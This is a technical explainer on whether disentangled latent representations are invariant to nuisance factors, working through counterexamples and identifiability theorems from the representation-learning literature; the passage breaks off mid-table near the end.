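# Whether disentangled representations are invariant to nuisance factors, and what independence penalties between latent parts achieve

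## What are disentanglement and invariance, and why is one expected to bring the other?

In representation learning, a branch of machine learning, a neural network called an encoder turns an input such as an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent vector or representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this vector to make a prediction. Any image has several causes, such as the object in view, the lighting and the camera. A representation is disentangled if it stores different causes in different parts of the vector. It is invariant to a cause if changing that cause does not change the representation. Researchers have expected disentanglement to bring invariance since at least 2012. They reason that if lighting is stored in its own part of the vector, a predictor that ignores that part will give the same answer in any light. Whether this is right depends on the definition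 of "disentangled", which varies across the literature.

### Two factors and two blocks

Handwritten digits make a convenient example. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, give class, stroke thickness and rotation as approximately independent factors behind MNIST, a widely used collection of digit images. Suppose that a program must name the digit, and that people wrote the digits with either a thin or a thick pen. The digit is the task factor, s, because it determines the label. Stroke thickness is the nuisance factor, n: it changes the look of the image and should not change the label. The image comes from both,

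x = g(s, n),

where g stands for whatever process turns a digit and a pen into pixels. The encoder f maps the image to two blocks,

f(x) = (z_t, z_n),

and the predictor h computes its answer from the task block alone, ŷ = h(z_t). The nuisance block z_n is meant for everything the task does not need. (Real images have more than two causes. Slant, position and paper can all go into n, which then becomes a list.)

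A classifier has no obvious use for z_n, but many methods include it because they also train the network to reconstruct the image, and the label "7" is not enough to reconstruct a thick 7. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on models that predict the latent representation of a future observation rather than reconstruct the observation itself, gives a short derivation. If the input consists of a signal s and a nuisance n, the log-likelihood of the input given the representation Z splits into log p(s | Z) + log p(n | s, Z). The second term is maximized only when Z contains n. Good reconstruction therefore requires Z to contain the nuisance, and the designer of a two-block encoder hopes that it goes into z_n.

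The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the usual starting point for such methods. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z | x) over latent vectors, typically a Gaussian whose mean and variances the network computes, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from a sample of that distribution. Training minimises, on average over the data,

E_q[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q lies from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. Little in this loss ties a factor to a coordinate of z. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* that any reversible remixing of the latent space gives the same reconstruction if the decoder undoes it. Disentanglement methods therefore add terms to the loss, many of which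 penalise statistical dependence between parts of z.

### Four properties with overlapping names

Mutual information is the standard measure of such dependence. For two variables A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. The sum is zero exactly when A and B are independent, and otherwise it is the amount by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. If half the digits are thick, thickness carries one bit. A task block that reveals the thickness of every image has I(z_t; n) = 1 bit. One that amounts to a hint which is right nine times in ten, for thin and thick strokes alike, has 0.53 bits.

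| Property | Condition | In the digit example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disentanglement | z_t is a function of s only, z_n a function of n only | one block holds the digit, the other the thickness |
| Invariance | z_t has the same value for g(s, n) and g(s, n′), whatever s, n and n′ are | redrawing a 7 with a thicker pen leaves z_t where it was |
| Zero leakage | I(z_t; n) = 0 | z_t is no help in guessing the thickness |
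| Block independence | I(z_t; z_n) = 0 | z_t is no help in guessing z_n |

Disentanglement in this strict form implies invariance. If z_t depends only on the digit, a thicker stroke cannot change it. The converse is false, because an encoder can keep only the digit in z_t and put a copy of the whole image in z_n. z_t is then invariant, but the representation is not disentangled. Since s and n are usually not both known during training, methods cannot impose strict disentanglement directly. They instead impose a statistical substitute, often block independence, whose formula contains neither s nor n.

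A block can also have either invariance or zero leakage without the other. Suppose the data contain only 1s and 7s, in equal numbers, and that 90% of the 1s are thin and 90% of the 7s are thick. A task block that stores only the digit is invariant to thickness, yet it leaks 0.53 bits about thickness because the two are correlated. Conversely, a block can be independent of thickness over the whole data set and still change whenever thickness changes, as long as the changes for different digits cancel out.

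Independence within each digit, I(z_t; n | s) = 0, matches invariance more closely. For a deterministic encoder, it is equivalent to invariance over the combinations of digit s and pen n that occur in the data. This is because once the digit is fixed, z_t is a function of n alone, and a function of n that is independent of n must be constant.

Published work uses "invariance" for more than one of these conditions. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) defines invariance to nuisance factors as statistical independence between the latent state and the nuisance, which is the same as zero leakage, and uses their mutual information as the loss. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) uses "exact nuisance invariance" to mean conditional independence given the task variable. Suter and colleagues define robustness by intervention.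 They hold the factor of interest fixed, set the nuisance to another value, and check whether the feature changes. This definition is the closest to what an engineer wants to know when a hospital replaces its scanner, and "invariance" has this meaning from here on.

### Where the expectation came from

The 2012 review *Representation Learning*, by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, distinguishes learning invariant features from learning to disentangle. "The central difference is the preservation of information," they write. Invariant features lose sensitivity to the nuisance, while disentangled features keep the information about it and represent it separately. The review favors disentangling because it is often hard to tell in advance which variations a task will need, and because one set of features may have to serve several tasks. Stroke thickness, for example, is a distraction when reading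 digits but essential for identifying the pen. The review recommends disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

They also expected a disentangled representation to be much more robust to the variation found in natural data. Bengio repeated the contrast in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) and added that a supervised learner could focus on the few parts of the representation relevant to its task. On this view, the latent vector as a whole is deliberately not invariant, since it still encodes the thickness. Invariance comes only from reading some of the parts, and so depends on the assumption that those parts contain no information about the nuisance.

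Later papers adopted both the assumption and the hope. Suter and colleagues describe a robot that learns one general set of features and then picks out those it needs for a given job. To grasp an object, it needs the features for shape and position, and the object's colour should not affect them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, list the ability to integrate out nuisance factors among the benefits that the field had claimed, but they were sceptical of the claims in general. After training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, they could not confirm a related claim, that disentangled features let a later classifier learn from fewer examples.

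Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, built almost exactly the two-block system described above. Their encoder produces e1 and e2, a predictor uses e1, and a decoder rebuilds the input from e2 and a corrupted copy of e1. The corruption makes e1 an unreliable source for the decoder, so training favours putting everything not needed for prediction into e2. Jaiswal and colleagues add that this competition alone can leave nuisance factors in e1, so they also penalise dependence between the blocks. One small network is trained to predict e2 from e1 and another to predict e1 from e2, while the encoder is trained to make both fail. Training uses no labels for nuisance factors.

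Jaiswal and colleagues trained a network on rotated digits, then tested it on digits whose strokes they had thinned or thickened by image processing, a change absent from the training set. Accuracy was 0.880 on thinned digits, and 0.958, 0.874 and 0.606 on digits thickened with filters of size two, three and four. The same network without the two adversaries scored between one and six points lower in each case, so the adversaries helped, but the predictions still depended on stroke thickness. Some of the drop at the largest filter size may come from digits that had become hard for anyone to read, and accuracy alone cannot show whether e1 changed. For lighting, viewing angle and rotation, they did examine e1 directly. They trained a classifier to recover the nuisance factor from e1 and wanted it to do no better than chance, which tests whether information about the nuisance leaks into e1.

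### What the usual definitions leave out

To conclude that storing factors separately makes a prediction stable, we need to show that changing n changes only z_n. This follows from the strict definition of disentanglement, but often not from the definitions in common use.

In *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024) show that a representation can satisfy modularity, a widely used criterion for disentanglement, and still vary with nuisances. Modularity requires each part of the representation to capture at most one factor. In their formal definition, once the value of that factor is known, the other task-relevant factors reveal nothing more about the part. This definition does not cover nuisances. If the task is to report a digit and its slant, a part that responds to the digit and ignores the slant is perfectly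 modular, even if it also varies with the thickness of the pen. Almudévar and colleagues show that a stronger property, minimality, rules this out. A part is minimal if, once its factor is known, the image reveals nothing more about the part. They also remark that researchers seldom measure invariance to nuisances, because one rarely knows what all the nuisances are.

Disentangling can also fall short of invariance when it separates only the labelled nuisances. *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (2022) describes typical disentangling methods as separating known nuisance factors but leaving unknown ones mixed with the predictive factors. A predictor that uses this mixed part of the representation is still exposed to the unlabelled nuisances.

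Even when all factors are known and labelled, a feature can score well on disentanglement and still shift when nuisance factors change. Suter and colleagues trained five kinds of VAE, with ten latent features each, on a benchmark of simple shapes that vary in shape, scale, orientation and position. To measure a feature's robustness, they hold its main factor fixed, vary the remaining factors and record the largest shift in the feature's average value. They average these worst cases over the values of the main factor, divide by the largest shift seen when nothing is fixed, and subtract the result from one, so a feature that never shifts scores 1. Across the 50 features, this score broadly agreed with an older one based on mutual information, with some exceptions. One feature tracked scale almost linearly and ranked in the top third by mutual information but in the bottom 4% for robustness,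 because changing the shape's position or orientation shifted it considerably. Scores that compare one feature with one factor at a time are averages, so they miss rare large effects and small effects that add up over several nuisance factors.

### The goal in 2026, and what depends on it

Researchers still expect disentanglement to bring invariance, as they did in 2012. *TransMASK* (2026), on robots that learn from human demonstrations, assumes that the human expert ignores nuisance variables, and it seeks a representation that inherits this invariance. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) aims for task latents that are not functions of any other latent variables, which is close to the strict definition. *SplitJEPA* (2026) divides its representation into an invariant half and a variant half, and the invariant half is supposed to exclude whatever the variant half holds. However,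 the same paper proves that observations alone are not enough to distinguish a clean invariant latent from one with variant information mixed in.

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) measured how far their representation was from invariance. They work on world models, networks that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, and they re-encode each video frame into four groups of latent numbers, two of which feed a reward predictor. They state that content that doesn't affect the reward should leave those two groups unchanged. To test this, they rendered identical simulated episodes of two tasks against different backgrounds. The two groups accounted for 21% of the resulting change in the latent numbers in one task and 26% in the other, compared with a little over half for the corresponding parts of the original latent. This is a large improvement, but the two groups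 are still not invariant, because a background irrelevant to the reward alters the predictor's input. The researchers trained without an independence penalty, and they name adding one as a natural next step.

A change in z_t does not always change the output, because the predictor may be flat in that direction. But when the nuisance moves z_t, it can affect the prediction, and so can anyone or anything able to alter the nuisance. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies robot policies that turn images and a written instruction into movements, with camera position as the nuisance. During training, one group of simulated tasks appeared only in views from the left and another only in views from the right. For the test, Kim and colleagues swapped the sides. The baseline policy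 never completed the task in its instructions. It often performed the task associated with the camera angle instead, scoring 0.73 on a measure of such substitutions, so moving the camera could change which task the robot carried out. A policy trained with separate task and domain latents had a success rate of 0.58 and a substitution score of 0.05, but it also had extra training data that the baseline lacked, so the separation may not account for all of the improvement.

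## Do independent latent parts keep the nuisance out of the task part?

Even perfect independence between the task block and the nuisance block does not guarantee that the task block excludes the nuisance. The task block can still reveal the nuisance, or it can reveal nothing about the nuisance and still change whenever the nuisance does. Examples with three bits show both failures. They assume unlimited data and zero training error, so a larger data set or a better optimiser would not prevent these failures.

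Under strict disentanglement, the task block is a function of s alone, so it cannot change with n. Checking this requires knowing the factors behind each image, or being able to change n and encode the image again. A training program typically has the images, the task labels and the two blocks, and from the blocks it can estimate only how strongly they depend on each other. How useful that estimate is depends on whether independence between the blocks implies that the task block does not change with n.

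| If the representation has | Is z_t invariant? | Is the leakage zero? | Are the blocks independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| disentanglement | yes | yes | yes |
| invariance | – | yes | no |
| zero leakage | no | – | no |
| block independence | no | no | – |

The "yes" entries for leakage and block independence hold only if s and n are independent in the data, which they were not in the example of thin 1s and thick 7s. Both "no" entries in the last column come from the encoder that stores only the digit in z_t and a copy of the whole image in z_n. Its blocks are dependent because both contain the digit, but this doesn't harm the predictor. The other "no" entries mark problems that can harm it.

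### Part of the nuisance in the task block

Let s, n1 and n2 be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the digit example, s decides between a 1 and a 7, n1 between a thin and a thick pen, and n2 between a left and a right slant. The nuisance is the pair n = (n1, n2). Now take the encoder

z_t = (s, n1), z_n = n2.

The predictor reads s from the task block and is always right. The decoder receives all three bits and can rebuild the image. The blocks are independent, because n2 is independent of the other two bits. The prediction error, the reconstruction error and the independence penalty are all at their minimum, but the task block still reveals the stroke thickness, so I(z_t; n) = 1 bit. The encoder the designer wanted, with z_t = s and z_n = (n1, n2), has the same loss, so nothing in training favours it.

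A short calculation limits how much can leak in this way. Write H(n | z_n) for the uncertainty about n that remains once z_n is known, which is zero when z_n determines n. For a nuisance with discrete values,

I(z_t; n) ≤ I(z_t; (n, z_n))
= I(z_t; z_n) + I(z_t; n | z_n)
≤ I(z_t; z_n) + H(n | z_n).

The first step holds because z_t carries at least as much information about the pair (n, z_n) as about n alone. The second is the chain rule for mutual information. The third holds because the information z_t adds about n, once z_n is known, cannot exceed the uncertainty about n that remains. In the example, the blocks share no information and one bit of the nuisance remains uncertain given z_n, so the bound is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is exactly the amount that leaks into z_t.

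An independence penalty acts only on I(z_t; z_n). It guarantees zero leakage if z_n also captures the whole nuisance. Otherwise, z_t can still contain nuisance information that z_n misses. Suppose stroke thickness is the only nuisance, the blocks are perfectly independent, and the best guess of thickness from z_n is right 90% of the time. Then H(n | z_n) can be as high as 0.47 bits, and the bound allows that much leakage.

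For a labelled nuisance, an engineer can estimate H(n | z_n), the information about n missing from z_n, by training a probe, a new classifier, to predict n from the frozen z_n. Unlabelled nuisances are harder to handle. For these, *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* describes a method that replaces each image's task block with an average over images of the same class and trains the network to keep the reconstruction unchanged. In the three-bit example, averaging over all the 7s removes n1 from the task block, so the decoder can draw thick and thin strokes correctly only if n1 is in z_n. The method therefore targets H(n | z_n), which an independence penalty does not affect.

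### A task block that changes without leaking

Even a nuisance block equal to n does not make the task block invariant. Let n now be a single fair bit for thin or thick, and add a fair bit u for a part of the drawing that affects neither the label nor the pen, such as an optional extra stroke: a bar through the 7 or a foot under the 1. The encoder is

z_t = (s, u XOR n), z_n = n,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. The predictor can still read s. The decoder can recover u by combining u XOR n with n. Since u is a fair coin, u XOR n is 0 half the time for thin strokes and half the time for thick ones. The leakage is zero, the blocks are independent, and z_n captures the nuisance completely. But if someone redraws the same digit with the other pen, the second bit of z_t flips, and it does so for every image. Under the definition that Quellec uses, independence from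 the nuisance, this block would count as ideally invariant.

Conditioning on the label does not reveal the problem either, because u XOR n is independent of n among both the 7s and the 1s. Independence within each digit was equivalent to invariance when digit and pen were the only causes of the image. That equivalence fails when u varies within each digit, and we have to hold u fixed as well to see the dependence, which gives I(z_t; n | s, u) = 1 bit. The example depends on this extra cause, because if s and n were the only causes and z_t always determined s, zero leakage would imply I(z_t; n | s) = 0, and therefore invariance. Real images have many causes like u, and most data sets don't label them.

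Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that a variable can be independent of the nuisance without being counterfactually invariant, meaning that it would have taken the same value had the nuisance been different. For one output bit and one nuisance bit, an image can respond in only four ways: the output is always 0, always 1, equal to the nuisance, or its opposite. We can measure how often the output is 0 for each value of the nuisance, but not which images respond in which way. If the output is 0 half the time in both cases, half the images could always give 0 and half always give 1, so that the nuisance affects none of them, or half could copy the nuisance and half reverse it, so that it affects all of them. The bit u behaves in the first way and u XOR n in the second, but both have the same joint distribution with the nuisance n.

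If the output is 0 with probability p whatever the nuisance is, their formulas allow the share of images that the nuisance leaves unaffected to be anywhere between |1 − 2p| and 1. A bit that is 0 in 90% of images must therefore be unaffected in at least 80% of them, but for a bit that is 0 in half of images, the share can be as low as zero. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions by itself bounds this share. They also show that invariant models have measure zero among the discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, so one with randomly drawn probabilities would almost never be invariant. Training does not draw models at random, so this result does not make invariance unlikely in practice, but it does mean that passing an independence test is weak evidence of invariance.

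*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives a more natural example. Pictures show two equally common types of car, seen from an angle that is uniform between −180 and 180 degrees. An encoder could record the true angle for one type and the mirrored angle for the other. The recorded angle then has the same distribution for both types, so it is independent of the type. If the other block holds the type, the decoder can undo the mirroring and rebuild the picture. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity, because each car has its own reference direction. They prove that it can remain even with unlimited training pairs of pictures known to show the same car.

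Whether the mirrored angle matters depends on the task. For a program that names the car, the angle belongs in the nuisance block, and the task block is invariant. The representation is still not disentangled, so invariance, zero leakage and block independence together do not guarantee disentanglement. For a program that estimates the angle, swapping one car for the other at the same viewpoint changes the task block. Szabó and colleagues did not see the ambiguity when they trained on rendered cars against a white background. When they used photographs as backgrounds, most transfers of the angle from one car to another were correct, but some produced the wrong viewpoint. They suggest that this may be because the data are more complex.

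### Rotated Gaussians

Entanglement of this kind does not need a carefully chosen code. Let s and n be independent standard normal variables, and rotate them by an angle θ:

z_t = s cos θ − n sin θ
z_n = s sin θ + n cos θ.

The covariance of the two outputs is sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ = 0. For variables that are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means independence, so the blocks are independent at every angle. The decoder can rotate back and lose nothing. The correlation between z_t and n, however, is −sin θ. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which gives

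I(z_t; n) = −log₂ |cos θ|.

The leakage is zero at 0 degrees, half a bit at 45 degrees and one bit at 60 degrees. It grows without limit towards 90 degrees, where the two blocks have swapped contents. The independence penalty is zero at every angle. The task block is also not invariant, since raising n by one unit at 45 degrees moves z_t by 0.71. The bound from the discrete case does not limit the leakage here, because a continuous nuisance can hold unlimited information and z_t determines n exactly once z_n is known.

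A prediction loss would discourage this rotation, since at 45 degrees z_t no longer gives s exactly. But it has no effect on a rotation that leaves s unchanged. For example, with a third independent standard normal variable u, the two parts could be z_t = (s, (u − n)/√2) and z_n = (u + n)/√2. These parts are independent and z_t predicts s perfectly, but z_t still contains half a bit of information about n.

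Statisticians have long known this as the factor rotation problem. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review it and explain why, with linear mixing, it arises only for Gaussian variables. If two independent coins take the values −1 and 1, for example, their sum and difference are dependent, because the difference must be 0 when the sum is 2. Independent component analysis uses such dependence to recover non-Gaussian sources from linear mixtures, up to their order and scale. But the usual VAE prior is a standard normal distribution, which does not change under rotation, so VAEs that use it face the same problem.

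Giving up Gaussian variables does not save a neural encoder, because it can also mix factors nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. Suppose that two numbers, x1 and x2, describe each data point, and let x1 be the task block, however contaminated it is with the nuisance. Define

z_n = P(x2 < ξ2 | x1 = ξ1),

where ξ1 and ξ2 are the values for the point at hand. In words, gather all points with the same x1 and replace x2 by its rank within that group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranks are spread evenly in every group, so they are independent of x1. Together with x1, the rank still identifies the point. One can first transform the data so that any smooth mixture of s and n takes the place of x1, and the construction works as before. Every such candidate for the task block therefore has an independent partner that preserves all the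 information. A penalty on the dependence between blocks restricts what z_n may be once z_t is given, but on its own it rules out no choice of z_t.

### What unlabelled data cannot decide

Locatello and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about disentanglement. Let z be a list of at least two independent latent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the range of z onto itself for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet changing any single entry of z changes every entry of f(z) almost everywhere. They call this mixing of the entries complete entanglement.

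The proof reduces every case to the rotated Gaussians. It replaces each factor by its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then converts this to a standard normal variable. An orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as a rotation by 45 degrees, mixes these variables without changing their joint distribution. Undoing the two conversions restores each factor's original distribution. The conversions act on one factor at a time, so only the matrix mixes the factors.

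For example, suppose thickness and slant are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A digit at (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0) on the normal scale. Rotation by 45 degrees leaves it there, and converting back gives (0.5, 0.5). A thicker digit with the same slant, at (0.9, 0.5), becomes (1.28, 0). The same rotation takes it to (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the thickness has moved both latent numbers by the same amount. Converting one variable at a time does not change mutual information, so each new latent number shares half a bit with thickness, as in the Gaussian case.

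Suppose a decoder generated the images from z. A second decoder that takes f(z), inverts f and then applies the first decoder produces the same images with the same probabilities. An unsupervised method receives only images, so it cannot determine whether z or f(z) is the true set of latents, however much data it has. If its representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z).

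In a simpler construction, *SplitJEPA* adds a function of the variant factor to the invariant block, and a modified decoder subtracts it. If the function is the square, two observations with invariant value 2 and variant values 1 and 2 get invariant blocks of 3 and 6. Reconstruction cannot reveal the change because no information is lost. An independence penalty normally would, because the altered block now depends on the variant factor stored in the other block. The maps of Locatello and colleagues pass both checks. *SplitJEPA* also shows that, under Gaussian assumptions, a model that learns by predicting one latent state from another can recover the true latents up to a rotation, which can still mix the blocks.

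Task labels remove part of the ambiguity by forcing the task block to contain s, but they do not constrain the other factors. An encoder can apply f to u and n alone and put one of the two outputs in the task block with s. The predictions are no worse and the blocks remain independent, but the task block now contains information about n.

The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also does not cover methods that use more than unlabelled, unrelated images, such as known pairs or video.

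Recent work supplies such assumptions by restricting how factors act on the data. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, derive several conditions of this type that do not depend on the distribution of the factors. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that each factor moves the observation in a direction at right angles to those of all the others, along with some technical conditions. They prove that the factors are then recoverable without labels, up to their order and a rescaling of each. For independent factors, they allow at most one to be Gaussian, the same exception as in linear independent component analysis. Their result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge, because right-angled effects are an assumption about the data of the kind the theorem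 requires. Someone still has to check whether pen thickness and slant, or lighting and shape, satisfy that assumption.

### A block that holds nothing

The easiest way to make two blocks independent is to make one of them constant, since a constant is independent of everything. If z_t contains the entire image and z_n is always zero, the predictor and the decoder both have all the information they need and the independence penalty is zero, but the task block contains all of the nuisance. If instead z_t = s and z_n contains the entire image, the mutual information between the blocks is H(s), or one bit for two equally common digits. The penalty is therefore lower for the encoder that leaks all of the nuisance into the task block than for the one that leaks none.

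Szabó and colleagues observed a version of this in trained networks and called it the shortcut problem. Their encoder produces one part for the viewpoint and another for the type of car. During training, the decoder must rebuild a picture from that picture's viewpoint part and the car part of a second picture, which shows the same car from another viewpoint. This should force the two parts to specialise. But if the viewpoint part is large enough to describe the whole picture, the decoder can rebuild the picture from that part alone and ignore the car part.

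They tested this on renderings of about 3,000 car types from 24 viewpoints. The car part had 1,024 numbers, and the viewpoint part had 2, 16 or 128. As the viewpoint part grew, the plain autoencoder became worse at combining the viewpoint of one car with the type of another. Pictures from the same viewpoint lay close together in the latent space when the viewpoint part had two numbers, but not when it had 128. A small viewpoint part avoids the problem, but finding the right size takes trial and error. The corrupted copy of the task part that Jaiswal and colleagues give their decoder works against the same solution.

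Szabó and colleagues instead added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pairs of pictures from artificial ones. A real pair shows one car from two viewpoints. In an artificial pair, the decoder makes the second picture from the car part of the first and the viewpoint part of an unrelated picture. If the decoder ignores the car part, the second picture shows the wrong car and the discriminator can reject the pair. With the discriminator, picture quality no longer depended on the size of the viewpoint part. However, the discriminator does not prevent mirrored angles, because artificial pairs made with them have the same distribution as real pairs.

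## When is there a proof that the task part is invariant?

Several theorems guarantee that the task block is invariant. They rely on pairs of images that share the task factor, a limit on how much information the task block holds, or an assumption about how each factor changes the image. None relies mainly on independence between the blocks. Most of the theorems based on image pairs or on how factors change the image also assume unlimited data and perfect training, while those based on an information limit hold for any encoder that meets their conditions.

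### Pairs that share the task factor

Suppose that every training example is a pair of images of the same digit, drawn with two pens chosen independently. Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, model such a pair as

x1 = g1(s, n1), x2 = g2(s, n2),

where g1 and g2 are unknown, smooth and invertible. The two functions can differ, so one view could be a photograph and the other a sound recording. The shared factor s and the private factors n1 and n2 are continuous and independent of one another, and the designer knows how many dimensions each of them has.

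Each view has its own encoder with a task block and a nuisance block. Training makes the two task blocks of a pair agree as closely as possible, under three constraints. The encoders must be invertible. The entries of the task block must have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other. The task block must be independent of the nuisance block.

The first theorem is that, with unlimited data, every solution has z_t = γ(s) for some invertible function γ. The task block then holds all of s and nothing else, so it is invariant in the strict sense. This is true whether or not training enforces the independence constraint.

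The proof is short. At the optimum the two task blocks agree for every pair, so

h1(s, n1) = h2(s, n2),

where h1 and h2 give the task block as a function of the factors behind each view. Now hold s and n2 fixed and let n1 vary. The right side stays the same, so the left side must too, and h1 cannot depend on n1. Invertibility then ensures that the block has not lost any of s. The derivatives of z_t with respect to n1 are all zero, so the determinant of the encoder's full derivative matrix splits into a factor for s and a factor for n1. An invertible encoder needs both to be nonzero.

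Independence is used only in a second theorem, about the nuisance block z_n. Lyu and colleagues conclude that, under the independence constraint, z_n is an invertible function of the private factor alone. Without the constraint, z_n may also contain a copy of the digit. This copy is a problem for someone who wants to combine the digit from one image with the pen from another, but not for a predictor that reads only the task block z_t. In this theory, the invariance of z_t comes from the pairing and doesn't require the independence constraint.

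Even the second theorem is too strong. Its proof goes from z_n being independent of s to z_n not changing with s, and this step fails when the private factor n has two or more dimensions. For example, let n be a pair of independent standard normal variables, and let z_n be that pair rotated by the angle s. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every angle, so z_n is independent of s, and the encoder is still invertible. But changing s changes z_n. This is the same gap between independence and invariance as in the XOR example, but in the nuisance block. The conclusion does hold if the private factor is a single number and both factors range over an interval. The first theorem does not use the step from independence to invariance.

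An experiment on synthetic data suggests that the independence penalty mainly removes shared information from the nuisance blocks, and that the task blocks exclude private information even without it. Lyu and colleagues generated 5,000 pairs with a two-dimensional shared factor and one private number per view, which was roughly four times as strong as the shared factor in one view and sixty times as strong in the other. The mutual information between the task blocks and the private numbers, estimated with a neural network, was at most 0.02 with or without the penalty. Between the nuisance blocks and the shared factor, it was 0.31 and 0.43 without the penalty, and 0.04 and 0.11 with it.

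### How much data the pairing needs

Lyu and colleagues also prove a version for a finite number of pairs, N. It limits how sharply the task block responds to small changes in the nuisance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E[ Σ (∂z_t,i / ∂n_j)² ] = O( (D·R_N + √(log(1/δ)/N) + ν²)^(2/3) ),

where the sum runs over all entries i of the task block and j of the nuisance. D is the number of entries in the task block. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available encoders could fit random noise on N examples. The last term, ν, is the error of the best encoder in the class, and more data does not reduce it.

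For a fully connected network with bounded weights, R_N shrinks like N^(−1/2). If ν is negligible, the bound therefore shrinks like N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many pairs. The bound applies to the squared sensitivity, so halving the bound on the sensitivity itself takes 64 times as many. A larger network reduces ν but raises R_N.

The argument behind the rate again uses only the agreement between views. A standard generalisation bound limits the average squared mismatch on new pairs to ε. If the nuisance in the first view is shifted by Δ in either direction, both shifted images must still roughly match the second view. The slope of z_t is therefore at most about √ε/Δ, plus an error of order Δ² because z_t may be nonlinear. The best choice of Δ gives a slope bound of order ε^(1/3), and squaring it gives the exponent 2/3. The theorem needs bounded third derivatives and an exactly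 invertible encoder, and it does not cover nuisance values near the ends of their range. Its constants are unknown in practice, so the rate can't be used to calculate how many pairs to collect.

The assumption that most needs checking is that n1 can vary while s and n2 stay fixed. If the same lamp lights both photographs in every pair, the views share the lighting, and the task block will keep it. Some correlation between n1 and n2 is less damaging. As long as every combination of the two occurs, exact agreement across views still makes the task block invariant to n1, although rare combinations contribute little to the loss when training is imperfect. Without invertibility, the task block can be constant, which makes it invariant and gives perfect agreement across views but leaves it useless.

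### Augmented pairs, with dependent factors

Natural pairs are scarce, so researchers often make them through data augmentation, which means cropping, recolouring or rotating an image. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case, defining content as whatever the augmentation never changes and style as whatever it may change. It treats the augmented image as a counterfactual, meaning the image that the same content would have produced with a different style.

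The proof makes three assumptions. First, the function from factors to image is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Second, the factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, so no region of factor combinations is missing. Third, each style variable has some chance of changing, possibly together with others, to any value in a neighbourhood of the old one. Content and style need not be independent, and content may even cause style.

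For an ordinary encoder f, which need not be invertible, the loss is

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)),

where x̃ is the augmented copy and H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely it spreads. The output lies in a unit cube with as many dimensions as the content. Every smooth encoder that minimises this loss is an invertible function of the content alone.

The proof begins with the Darmois construction, which the previous section used to build an independent partner for any contaminated task block. Here it turns the content into uniformly distributed numbers. Augmentation does not change these numbers, and no distribution on the cube has more entropy than the uniform one, so this encoder reaches the lowest possible loss. Any other minimiser must therefore also have uniform outputs that agree perfectly across augmented views. If its output depended on style, then in some region a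 change of style would move the output, and augmentation would make such changes with positive probability, which contradicts perfect agreement. Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer the result as an explanation for the success of contrastive learning, which pulls two views of one image together and pushes different images apart. With many examples, the contrastive loss approximates the loss above.

A test of the theorem used synthetic data with five content and five style variables, and measured R², the share of variance in content or style that a regression on the learned block explains. For content, R² was at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, it was 0.07 when all variables were independent and the style variables always changed, 0.37 when variables were correlated within content and within style, and 0.80 when style also depended on content.

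A block that holds only content can predict style if content causes style, so the 0.80 is compatible with perfect invariance, as in the example of the thin 1s and thick 7s. The 0.37 is harder to reconcile with invariance. Content and style were independent in that setting, so a block that held only content could not have predicted style, which suggests that training failed to remove some of the style. von Kügelgen and colleagues count the content as identified in all settings, but a high score for content shows only that the block contains content, and the block may contain other information too.

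Their second experiment shows a further difficulty with real augmentations. They rendered objects of seven classes under a coloured spotlight, trained an encoder with eight outputs on image pairs, and tried to predict each factor from the outputs. They measured accuracy for the class and R² for the other factors.

| What differs between the two views | Object class | Spotlight position | Background hue |
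| --- | --- | --- | --- |
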